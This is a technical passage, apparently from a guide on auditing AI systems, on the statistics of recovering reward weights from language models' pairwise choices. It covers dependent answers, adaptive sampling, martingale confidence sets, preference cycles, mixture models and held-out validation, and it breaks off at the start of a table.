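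Reading 0.56 as the weight in a fresh conversation assumes that a balanced history has the same effect as no history, but Temkit found that even a balanced history moved models towards "no".

Neighbouring answers may be correlated because one influences the next or because the questions share a subject. Randomising the earlier answers separates these explanations. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a judge sees an earlier score for the same item, drawn at random from below the acceptance threshold. Because the score is random, it cannot share a cause with the judge's verdict. An auditor could likewise insert random earlier answers into a conversation and measure how much they change the next one.

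### Answers that influence each other

Judgements can also influence each other. Suppose 100 copies of an assistant each answer a request, read the answers of four other copies, and keep revising their own. The auditor sees only the final answers, and only once, so they can't use the order of the answers to tell which influenced which.

Daskalakis, Dikkala and Panageas (2019), in *Regression from Dependent Observations*, extend logistic regression to data of this kind. In the notation of pairwise choices, with yᵢ equal to 1 or −1, their model becomes

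log-odds of yᵢ = 1, given all the other answers = θ·Δφᵢ + η·Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ.

The matrix A records which copies can influence which others, and how strongly relative to other links. The auditor has to know A, but the overall strength η is unknown. If every copy reads four others and gives them equal weight, each link has Aᵢⱼ = ¼, and the sum is the average of the four answers.

The probability of a whole set of answers is then

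P(y) = exp(½Σᵢ(θ·Δφᵢ)yᵢ + ½ηΣᵢ﹤ⱼAᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ) / Z(θ, η).

This is a version of the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Z makes the probabilities add up to one, so it is the sum of the numerator over every possible set of answers. With 100 answers, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰. Because Z changes with θ and η, the auditor can't leave it out when looking for the best weights, and for most large networks nobody can compute it exactly.

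The statistician Julian Besag proposed a substitute in the 1970s called the pseudolikelihood, which is the product of each answer's probability given all the others. Z cancels out of each probability, which leaves a logistic regression with one extra feature, the weighted sum of the answers that might have influenced the one being predicted.

Suppose there are many separate pairs of copies, and the two copies in each pair influence each other, with θ = 0.4 and η = 1. Adding up the four possible outcomes for a pair shows that each copy is cautious 64% of the time, so ordinary logistic regression would overestimate θ as 0.58. The pseudolikelihood instead uses the log-odds of caution in two cases, which are 1.4 when the partner is cautious and −0.6 when the partner is direct. The midpoint of these two figures is θ, and half the gap between them is η.

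The pseudolikelihood is not the probability of the data, since each answer appears both as an outcome and as a feature of other outcomes. Daskalakis and colleagues show that it works anyway, because of two facts:

- Its gradient is small at the true parameters. Each answer's term averages zero given the other answers. If the total influence on any one answer is limited, changing that answer moves the sum of the terms by only a bounded amount, so most of the errors cancel. The average gradient is then of order 1/√n.
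- It is strongly concave, which means that its curvature is at least some fixed positive amount in every direction, including that of η.

These two facts together imply that the estimate is close to the truth, as in the bound for independent pairwise choices, but here the proof of each fact has to account for dependence between answers.

For a fixed number of features, the error in θ and η shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as for independent judgements. For this to hold, the features must vary in every direction, and the features, weights and η must stay within fixed limits. The matrix A must also be symmetric, the absolute values in each row must add up to at most 1, and the squares of all its entries must add up to at least a fixed multiple of n. If each of the 100 copies exchanges answers with four others, each row has four entries of 1/4, which add up to 1, and the squares of all the entries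 add up to 100 × 4 × 1/16 = 25, or n/4.

The theorem gives a rate but no standard error, and the standard error from logistic-regression software is unreliable because the software treats the terms as independent. An auditor can instead simulate many new sets of answers from the fitted model, refit the model to each set and measure the spread of the estimates. The simulation doesn't require Z, because a computer can update one answer at a time using the formula for that answer's log-odds.

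### Many features and corrupted answers

In *High Dimensional Logistic Regression Under Network Dependence*, Mukherjee, Niu and colleagues (2021) add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many estimates to exactly zero. If only a few of the d true weights are nonzero, and d is small compared with n, the error shrinks as √(log d / n). Going from 33 features to 1,000 would raise this by only about 40%. If the auditor already knows η, d can be larger than n. Their main theorem in effect requires each answer to depend on a limited number of others, although they also allow that number to grow slowly with n.

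A few mislabelled answers can distort a pseudolikelihood estimate. Liu, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Estimation for Dependent Binary Network Data*, reduce the influence of answers that the rest of the network predicts with great confidence, because errors in those answers are the most misleading. At one setting of their method, an answer that its neighbours make 98% likely gets about 7% of its usual weight. The estimate still converges at the 1/√n rate when the data are clean. The method estimates only η, in a model without features, so it can't yet recover reward weights, though the paper mentions regression as a possible extension.

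### When influence and weights look the same

Now suppose that each of the 100 copies sees the overall vote instead of four particular answers. If 70 are cautious, the average answer is 0.4 (counting cautious as 1 and direct as −1), and every copy sees roughly that number. We can then learn little more from the data than that θ + 0.4η is about 0.85. The assistant may have a weight of 0.85 and ignore the other copies, or a weight of 0.45 and follow them with η = 1. The squares of the entries of A add up to about 1, however many copies there are, so the condition on A fails. Daskalakis and colleagues cite proofs that no method can reliably recover both parameters in this case.

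Pseudolikelihood fails badly here. The average of the other copies' answers is 0.394 for a cautious copy and 0.414 for a direct one, because each copy's own answer is excluded. This average therefore predicts each answer perfectly, and the estimate of η goes to minus infinity. This is the same separation problem that produces infinite weights in ordinary logistic regression.

Very strong influence causes the opposite problem. If each answer mostly follows the others, the features hardly affect it and θ becomes impossible to estimate. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Panageas (2020), in *Logistic regression with peer-group effects via inference in higher-order Ising models*, therefore require a limit on the total influence, which keeps θ identifiable, and enough influence between particular answers, which keeps η identifiable. They also let an answer depend on a group's combined behaviour, such as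 whether its majority is narrow, and prove an error bound of order √(d/n).

A shared cause that the features leave out can also look like influence. If copies read only answers to their own template, the estimate of η would include any agreement caused by the template's subject. Randomly assigning the answers each copy reads would break the link between the subject and those answers. If each copy reads only a few answers, this would also give the copies different averages to react to.

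### Comparisons chosen from earlier results

Answers from fresh conversations can still affect each other's place in the data if the auditor uses early results to decide what to ask next. Mazeika and colleagues chose their pairs of outcomes this way, in five steps:

1. Draw a random regular graph, in which every outcome is linked to the same number of others. Ask the model about each linked pair and fit the Thurstone model.
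2. For every pair not yet asked about, calculate the difference between the two estimated mean utilities, and count how many comparisons the two outcomes have had in total.
3. Keep the pairs that rank near the bottom on both measures. These are close calls between outcomes with few comparisons. If there are too few such pairs, relax the cut-offs.
4. Take a random batch of them, and fill any remaining places with random pairs.
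5. Ask about the batch, add the answers to the data, refit the model and return to step 2.

They report that this gave more accurate utilities than random sampling with the same number of questions. They also describe an optional last step that uses the fitted model's confident predictions as answers for pairs that nobody asked about. That step adds no evidence, so an auditor who counted those predictions as judgements would overstate the precision of the estimate.

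The likelihood keeps its usual form when earlier results influence which pair is judged next. The probability of the whole record is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of choosing each pair given the results so far, and the probability of each answer given the pair. If the selection rule uses only recorded results, the first kind doesn't contain θ, so dropping it changes neither the maximum likelihood estimate nor the posterior.

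Ordinary confidence intervals can still fail, because they describe what would happen if the auditor repeated the same comparisons, but different answers would have led to different comparisons. Suppose an assistant is cautious half the time. The auditor asks one question, stops if the answer is direct, and otherwise asks one more. The share of cautious answers is 0% with probability 1/2, 50% with probability 1/4 and 100% with probability 1/4. Its average is 37.5%, although the true probability of a cautious answer is 50%.

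Stopping rules cause similar trouble in larger samples. If θ is zero and the auditor checks the 95% interval after every ten answers, up to 100, stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero, the reported interval will be wrong about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

### Martingale bounds and Bayesian updating

In the two-question example, the auditor asks 1.5 questions on average and gets 0.75 cautious answers, so the expected number of cautious answers is still half the expected number of questions. More generally, the running total of (yₜ − pₜ)Δφₜ, with yₜ again coded as 1 or 0, has an expected change of zero at every step, whichever comparison the auditor picks. This makes the total a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. Bounds for martingales can therefore replace those that require independence.

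One such bound starts from a prior. For each candidate θ, the auditor divides the average likelihood under the prior by the likelihood at θ. Each new answer multiplies this ratio by the probability that the prior and the earlier answers gave it, divided by its probability under θ. Let q and p be these two probabilities for a cautious answer. If θ is the true weight, the average multiplier is

p·(q/p) + (1 − p)·((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 1,

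so the ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The weights whose ratio is below 20 therefore form a 95% confidence set, however the auditor chose the comparisons and whenever the auditor stopped.

For 70 cautious answers out of 100 and a uniform prior on the probability of caution, this set runs from 54% to 83%, compared with 60% to 78% for the ordinary interval. Neither accounts for the templates. The set is wider because it has to stay valid no matter when the evaluator looks at the results. A poor prior makes the set wider but does not invalidate it.

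Bayesian updating needs no adjustment, because the selection rule drops out of the posterior. Its intervals are usually narrower, but their guarantee is weaker, because they contain the true weight 95% of the time on average over weights drawn from the prior, not necessarily for any particular weight. An auditor who keeps asking until the posterior strongly favours caution will eventually get that result even if θ is zero. The martingale bound is therefore safer for claiming that a lean exists, though the posterior is more convenient for deciding what to ask next.

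Both approaches assume that the choice model is right and that the answers do not influence each other. The second assumption matters more with adaptive selection, which selects questions where the options are nearly tied, because earlier answers affect those questions most.

### Preventing and recording dependence

The simplest precaution is to use a fresh context for every judgement. Temkit recommends this for evaluation pipelines, and Xie and Alanwar recommend it for ambiguous items. They point out that storing the model's processing of the shared instructions recovers most of the savings from batching. An auditor who has to batch can also judge a sample of the items individually to measure how much batching changes the answers.

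Fresh contexts are less suitable if the auditor wants to know how an assistant behaves late in a long conversation. In that case, the auditor can run many separate conversations and treat each one as a cluster, without assuming how earlier judgements in a conversation affect later ones.

Asking questions in random order helps whenever they share a context. In a linear model, autocorrelation r multiplies the variance of a feature's weight by about (1 + r·rₓ)/(1 − r·rₓ), where rₓ is the correlation between the feature's values in consecutive questions. If the auditor asks all the questions that mention a doctor first, rₓ is close to 1, and with r = 0.5 the variance triples. In random order, rₓ is about 0 and the variance doesn't change. The auditor also needs to randomise or balance the order of the two options within each question. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models are nearly indifferent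 between two options, they often pick the same letter in both orders, and an adaptive rule selects many such pairs.

The auditor should write down the selection rule and the stopping rule before starting, and log every question in order, including those left out of the final fit. Without that log, nobody can check that the rule used only recorded results, or simulate the procedure with known weights to see how often its intervals are right. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also recommends recording where conversations begin and end and when the context resets. The auditor can set aside part of the budget, perhaps 100 of 500 judgements, for pairs drawn at random in advance. Adaptive selection doesn't affect those pairs, so they provide an ordinary interval to compare with the adaptive estimate.

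## When no single set of weights fits

Sometimes no weights in the assumed model reproduce a system's choice probabilities. Statisticians call this misspecification. It differs from ambiguity, where many weights fit equally well, and is easier to overlook because the software still returns a single estimate with a small standard error.

### The closest weights

Suppose that an assistant answers 90% of questions about medicine and 40% of questions about cooking cautiously, and that the auditor fits one weight for caution with no feature for the subject. If 80% of the questions are about medicine and the rest are about cooking, the share of cautious answers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%, and the estimate approaches log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If only 20% are about medicine, the share is 50% and the estimate approaches 0. The same assistant therefore appears to lean strongly towards caution in one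 audit and not at all in the other. Neither estimate matches the log-odds of caution on either subject, which are 2.20 for medicine and −0.41 for cooking.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what a Bradley–Terry fit finds in such cases. Write q for the actual probability of choosing the first option in a comparison and p for the fitted one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

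q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With unlimited data, the fit minimises the average divergence over all comparisons, counting each one as often as the auditor asked it. When 80% of the questions are about medicine, p = 0.8 gives an average of 0.106. Setting p = 0.9 would match the medical answers exactly but raise the average to 0.150, because the divergence for cooking would double.

More judgements only make the wrong answer look more certain. With 10,000 independent answers, the 95% interval is 1.34 to 1.44 for one set of questions and −0.04 to 0.04 for the other. Makur and Singh (2025) prove a general version of this in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*. For any true choice probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1, the estimate converges to the best-fitting weights as quickly as it would converge to the true weights if the model were correct.

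An auditor who knows how often each subject comes up in practice can reweight the answers to match. If each subject counts for half, both sets of questions give a 65% share of cautious answers and a weight of 0.62. That weight predicts the overall share for an even mix of medicine and cooking. To predict the share for either subject alone, the auditor has to add a feature for the subject.

### Testing whether any rewards fit

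The Bradley–Terry model restricts the choice probabilities even when every option has its own reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that it can represent a set of probabilities only if each option can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in every comparison equal the ratio of the two options' numbers. Odds therefore multiply, so if a system chooses A over B and B over C with odds of 4 to 1 each, under this model it must choose A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time.

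Now suppose the system chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. An auditor who compares only A with B and B with C gets a perfect fit, with A best and C worst. Comparing only B with C and C with A also gives a perfect fit, but with B best and A worst. If the auditor asks about all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are equal, and the model wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. A chain of comparisons can't reveal this kind of failure because it has no loop in which the odds must be consistent.

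Some preference data fit a reward model because of how the pairs were built. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from two fixed distributions. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Bou and colleagues built their pairs for *The Alignment Auditor* this way, with one text from the detoxified model and one from the baseline. Their linear reward could still fit such pairs badly, but an unrestricted reward would fit them whatever the two models were like, so a good fit would not be evidence that either model has consistent preferences.

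Makur and Singh offer a formal test for the Bradley–Terry model, Thurstone's model with equal variances, and similar models in which the choice probability is a fixed function of the difference in reward. They split the judgements on each pair in two and fit the rewards to one half. In the other half, suppose that the first option wins z of k judgements and the fitted probability is f. For each pair they calculate

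z(z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2f·z/k + f².

The first term is the share of pairs of judgements in which the option won both times. If the judgements are independent, this averages p², where p is the true probability, so the whole expression averages (p − f)². Squaring the difference between z/k and f would give a positive average even for a perfect model, because z varies by chance. Makur and Singh sum the expression over all pairs and reject the model if the total is above the 95th percentile of totals simulated from models that do fit.

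This calculation relies heavily on the judgements being independent. If all k judgements share a template and have correlation ρ, the first term averages p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the excess over p² is 0.063, as large as an error of 25 percentage points in the fitted probability would produce. The test can then reject a model that predicts the average choices perfectly.

When the auditor compares every pair of n options k times, the smallest typical error in the probabilities that a test can reliably detect shrinks as 1/√(nk). Makur and Singh applied their test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, which collects judgements of which of two language models gave the better answer. The test rejected the statistical model on about 10% of random splits of the data when it included only a few of the most frequently compared language models, and on about 60% when it included 21. Larger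 groups may be harder to fit, but they can also make small errors easier to detect. The test also treated "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, so a habit of favouring the first answer would count as a failure of the statistical model.

### Cycles in language models' choices

Chawla and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks with 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

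Their test uses a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If a system chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Any model with one reward per option and identically distributed, independent noise has this property. The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate.
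2. For every three items in that order, measure how far the frequency for the outer pair falls short of the required minimum, and average the shortfalls.
3. Fit an increasing curve that turns the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice probability.
4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve, and compare their shortfalls with the observed one.

The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. This also held when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and presentation order separately. The excess ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman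 rather than the athlete.

The derivation of the curve in step 3 assumes that the items' rewards lie close together, which may not be true of cities whose populations differ greatly. The curve therefore does not cover every possible single-reward model. Rejecting the curve is strong evidence against a single ordering with simple noise, but not quite a proof.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model mixes several consistent orderings. For example, a system might follow the ordering A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. It would then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although every ordering is consistent. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785.

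In their mixture Bradley–Terry model, the system first draws an ordering k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses according to the rewards in that ordering:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)/(1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))].

They fitted the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo with at most five orderings, or components, and a prior that favours few of them. They summarised each fit by its effective component count, exp(−Σₖ πₖ log πₖ), which is 2 for two equally common components and 1.4 for a 90%/10% split. The table gives the posterior mean of this count.

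| Language model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

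† The fit failed the study's convergence checks, so the count is unreliable.

Human answers to the Moral Machine had an effective count of 2.57 components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, as Gemma 4 31B's single component did. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives instead. A mixture is a natural description of the human data because the answers came from many people. For a single language model, a mixture has to be justified by how well it explains and predicts the model's choices.

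### How strong is the evidence for mixtures?

The best evidence comes from pairs of items that Chawla and colleagues left out of the fit. For most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted choices between these pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. A component that only captured quirks of individual pairs would not have helped with new ones. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. A high count does not reliably mean better predictions, however, because several models had high counts on those last two tasks, including OLMo, with 4.86 on city populations.

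The counts also don't match the results of the transitivity test. Eight of the 28 combinations had an effective count of 1.00, yet all eight violated strong stochastic transitivity. For OLMo on half-lives, the excess was nearly eight percentage points, one of the largest in the study. A one-component fit is a noisy Bradley–Terry model, which cannot produce such violations, so something else must explain them.

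High counts are also hard to interpret because they approach the maximum that the fit allows. If the count is 4.89, the true number of orderings could be higher, or the choices might not come from a small number of orderings at all. Chawla and colleagues tested their procedure on synthetic data and report that it recovers up to four components well, although the tests they describe used one, two, three and five. In the example they show with five, the estimated rewards had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, but the estimates for rarer components were less accurate. Recovery was also poor when many components resembled each other, or when coin tosses dominated the choices.

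These tests used data generated by the mixture model, so they show whether the procedure can find a real mixture but not whether it also reports mixtures when there are none. It would be useful to simulate a single ordering, give each pair its own random disturbance that stays the same in every repetition, and see how many components the fit returns.

The credible intervals are very narrow, with OLMo's interval on city populations running from 4.84 to 4.87. The likelihood treats every sampled answer as an independent draw, but fifty items make only 1,225 pairs. Sampling each pair once more under all eight combinations of wording and order adds 9,800 answers but no new pairs or prompts.

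Suppose there are ten samples per combination, and answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.1 that the orderings don't explain. The design effect is then 1 + 79 × 0.1 = 8.9, so the intervals should be about three times as wide. OLMo's would still span only about 0.09, so treating the samples as independent doesn't fully explain why the intervals are narrow. They are also calculated as if the mixture model were correct, and they don't include uncertainty about the prior or the limit of five components.

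Dependence between answers could matter more for the number of components. An extra component that raises the log-likelihood by 90 when every answer counts fully would raise it by only about 10 after down-weighting. The prior might then favour a fit with fewer components. Repeating the analysis with a down-weighted likelihood would show how many components remain.

### Other explanations for cycles

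A fixed rule can also create a cycle. Suppose room A costs €100 and has a poor view, room B costs €120 and has a better one, and room C costs €140 and has the best. An assistant takes the room with the better view if the prices differ by €20 or less, and the cheaper room otherwise. It chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. This cycle arises without any noise or competing orderings. Amos Tversky studied such rules in people in 1969.

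Unequal noise can violate strong stochastic transitivity without creating a cycle. Suppose that, in the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used, A, B and C have means of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The system then chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 57% of the time, but A over C only 69% of the time, when strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 84%. The majority choices still follow a single ordering of A, then B, then C. In this model they always follow the order of the means, so it cannot explain a true cycle such as GPT-OSS's.

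Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture from correlated noise, and their own procedure may have introduced such noise. They labelled the two items in each pair with random letters to avoid favouring any label. But according to their printed algorithm, they drew the letters once per pair and kept them for every wording, order and repetition. If a model tends to choose the letter Q, its answers about any pair that includes Q will all lean toward the item with that letter. This effect would remain even if they analysed each wording and order separately. Drawing new letters for every question would remove it.

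It would be rash to call every component a value system, because factual tasks produce several components too. Denver ranks third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components for city populations and 41st in the dominant one, when its actual rank was 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and speak of plural values only for moral and aesthetic choices. The fit works the same way in both cases, so it cannot distinguish confusion from plural values.

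### What a third option reveals

Pairwise choices can also hide a mixture of preference orderings. Suppose a system ranks its options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. It chooses each option in every pair 50% of the time, just like a system that chooses at random. But when it chooses among all three, it never picks B, whereas the random system picks B a third of the time.

The average reward in a mixture is just as hard to recover. An assistant that is cautious 70% of the time might always have a weight of 0.85. It might also switch between two equally common states, being cautious 99.99% of the time in one and 40.01% in the other. The weights in those states are 9.21 and −0.41, which average 4.40. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no method can recover the average reward of every such two-part mixture, even from unlimited comparisons.

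Options may also have correlated rewards. If something about a conversation makes one cautious answer more attractive to an assistant, it probably does the same for another cautious answer. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) model the rewards of all the options as a joint normal distribution with any means, variances and correlations. They prove that for three or more options, infinitely many such distributions give the same pairwise choice probabilities.

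Counting the unknowns gives some intuition for this result. A pairwise probability depends only on the mean difference between two rewards divided by the standard deviation of that difference, so each pair supplies one number. Once the arbitrary zero point and scale are fixed, the model has n − 2 more unknowns than there are pairs of options. With three options, there are four unknowns and three pairs.

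Best-of-three choices supply the missing information. Suppose that an assistant picks between two cautious answers and a direct one, and that all three rewards have the same mean and variance. Every pairwise choice is then even. If the rewards of the cautious answers have a correlation of ρ and the direct answer's reward is independent of both, the probability of picking the direct one from all three is

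1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π).

The probability of choosing the third answer is 33% when ρ = 0, 43% when ρ = 0.8 and 50% when ρ = 1, where the two cautious answers are effectively one option. Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce predict 33% in every case, because they assume that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify the means and covariances. They first obtain the frequency of every ranking of three options. For example, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is the probability of choosing B over C minus the probability of choosing B from all three, so an auditor should collect choices from pairs as well as from triples. After subtracting their average, three rewards can be plotted as a point in a plane, which the six rankings divide into six wedges. The probabilities of the wedges determine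 the normal distribution. For larger sets, the proof combines the results for different triples through the pairs they share.

The number of judgements their guarantee requires grows as n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error. They prove that it cannot grow much more slowly. But the number also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Since γ is at most 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The result is useful for showing which data to collect, but not for choosing a sample size.

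The experiments used synthetic data and people's ratings of sushi, jokes and films. On one synthetic data set with strong correlations and equal means, the correlated model correctly predicted 79% of people's new choices from their earlier ones when trained on best-of-three choices, and 50% when trained on pairs. On the real data, best-of-three training improved accuracy over a model with no correlations by at most about two percentage points, and often not at all. The correlated model trained on pairs was usually less accurate than the one with no correlations. An auditor with only pairwise data is therefore probably better off leaving the correlations out.

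### Near-duplicate options

Adding a near-copy of an option makes some comparisons more common, which changes which weights fit best. This matters little if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because the true rewards then fit every comparison, but if the model is wrong, a copy can even change which option ranks highest.

Suppose an assistant chooses A over B 90% of the time, C over A 70% of the time and C over B 60% of the time. If the auditor compares every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues extend an earlier proof to show that this also holds with a ridge penalty. C's average is 65% and A's is 60%, so C ranks first. Adding a paraphrase of B that the assistant treats exactly like B raises A's average to 70% and lowers C's to 63%. A now ranks first, although the auditor has learned nothing new about the assistant.

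The weighted estimator of Procaccia and colleagues weights each option by the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option in the data. It multiplies each comparison's term in the log-likelihood by the weights of both options, and also weights the penalty. If B and its paraphrase split B's original weight equally, the averages return to their original order, with C first.

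An option and its near-copy don't have to split their weight equally. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, options at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last option at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. Their combined weight of 0.42 is slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards also barely change if the copy is close enough and similar options have similar rewards.

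They tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three kinds of reader with different interests in food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard estimator gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance. After they added near-copies, it gave the highest average reward to descriptions about art. The weighted estimator's rewards stayed about the same. They designed this example to show the problem and note that it does not measure how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

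The hard part for an auditor is choosing the space and the measure of distance. Two answers may use almost the same words and differ only in a warning that has a large weight in the assistant's objective. The weighted estimator still returns the closest weights for a particular mix of options, but that mix is now spread evenly over the space the auditor chose instead of being set by the data.

### Preferences that are not linear

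In a linear reward, each extra unit of a feature is worth the same. Suppose a hotel assistant's reward instead falls by the square of the price in hundreds of euros, and a view always adds 1. Between rooms at €50 and €100, the reward falls at a rate of 1.5 per €100, so a view appears to be worth €67. Between rooms at €150 and €200, it falls at 3.5 per €100, so the same view appears to be worth €29. Adding the squared price as a feature solves the problem and keeps the reward linear in its weights, so the usual fitting methods still work.

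Features can also interact, as when an assistant favors brevity only if the question is simple. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes the priorities of language-model judges with a logistic model that combines their judgements of separate attributes linearly. It cautions that the judges may not combine attributes this way, since the weights may vary with the query. This could explain why, for three of the four judges, fine-tuning on all the data worked better than adjusting the weights.

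An auditor can look for interactions by comparing predicted and observed choices within groups, such as simple and difficult questions. Including every interaction adds many weights to estimate, since 20 features produce 190 products of two different features, each with its own weight. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses simulations to illustrate the bias from wrongly assuming linear preferences. It reports that its alternative algorithm does nearly as well as linear regression when preferences are linear, so protecting against the bias seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

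A few judgements can rarely show that preferences are not linear. For each of 80 evaluators, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) looked for every set of positive weights that agreed with a few of the evaluator's choices, and found at least one for 78 of them. But it used at most four choices per evaluator and 180 in total, an average of just over two. Weights on several criteria can easily fit so few choices, so this is only weak evidence that the evaluators' preferences were linear. The two failures are also hard to interpret, because the method allows no noise, so one careless answer can leave no weights that fit.

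## Testing recovered objectives

Estimated weights can be wrong because the software has a mistake, because the choice model doesn't fit, because the evaluation covered too few situations, or because the system behaves differently elsewhere. A test is stronger if it can expose more of these errors. In rising order of strength, an auditor can check whether the method

1. recovers known weights from simulated choices,
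2. predicts judgements left out of the fit,
3. predicts whole clusters left out of the fit,
4. recovers an objective that somebody deliberately trained into a system, and
5. predicts what the system does in a different task.

### Simulated data

In a simulation, the auditor picks the weights, generates choices from them, runs the full analysis and compares the estimates with the true weights. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how often the intervals contain the true weights. The simulations are easy to run because the auditor doesn't have to query the system.

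The result of a simulation depends on the assumptions the auditor gives it. If the auditor in the running example simulates 100 independent answers, the ordinary 95% interval contains the true weight about 95% of the time, and the method looks sound. If the simulated answers have a correlation of 0.3 within each of ten templates, the same interval contains the true average weight only about 69% of the time. A simulation can reveal only the problems its designer included, and it provides no evidence that a real system chooses in the assumed way.

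### Held-out judgements

The next test uses real choices. The auditor fits the weights to some of the judgements and predicts the rest. Mazeika and colleagues did this for language models of many sizes and found that the predictions became steadily more accurate with scale, and that cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses settled every pair.

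Larger models were also more decisive, which may explain part of the rise. When a model is nearly indifferent, chance partly determines which option it chooses, and no fit can predict that. But decisiveness alone doesn't produce high accuracy, because firm preferences that follow no single ordering would still be unpredictable.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the procedure in 2026 with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. Three concerned lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned US policies. All 28 fits passed the study's threshold of 85% held-out accuracy, with an average of 94.4% and a range of 88.9% to 100%. The researchers chose the pairs used for fitting adaptively but tested on a random 5% of pairs, so the selection rule could not distort the test set.

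But a fit can be highly accurate because the choices are easy to predict. The outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list include receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any sensible ranking gets such pairs right. If 80% of the held-out pairs are that easy, a fit that gets those right and guesses the rest will be 90% accurate. In the 2026 study, saving 1,000 people competed with saving one, so a rule of saving more lives would predict many choices. The policies had no such numbers, and their average accuracy was the lowest of the four, at 92.1%.

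Accuracy also doesn't measure magnitudes. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it named the option that the model chose more often. Doubling every mean utility would make the predicted probabilities much more extreme but leave that score unchanged. An auditor who wants to interpret the size of the weights should therefore report a Brier score too.

Pairs with an obvious order provide another check. In the 2026 study, the fitted utilities almost perfectly followed the number saved within each religion, nationality or species. In an online discussion of the earlier study, Mazeika recalled that sampling about 2n log n comparisons of n outcomes gave utilities that correlated 90% to 97% with those from comparing every pair. For 500 outcomes, that is roughly 6,200 comparisons, or 5% of the pairs. With every pair included, sums of money were often all correctly ordered, which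 suggests that some misordered sums in the published fits came from sampling rather than the model's preferences.

### Held-out clusters

A random split makes an estimate look more accurate than it is when judgements come in groups, because members of the same group end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose the auditor in the running example fits a separate probability of caution for each template. The auditor can imitate a random split by hiding one answer at a time and predicting it from the other nine answers to the same template. The auditor can test on new templates by hiding a whole template and predicting its answers from the overall share of cautious answers in the other nine. The table compares the Brier scores with those of a model that has only one weight.

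| Model | One answer hidden at a time | One template hidden at a time |
|---|---|---|
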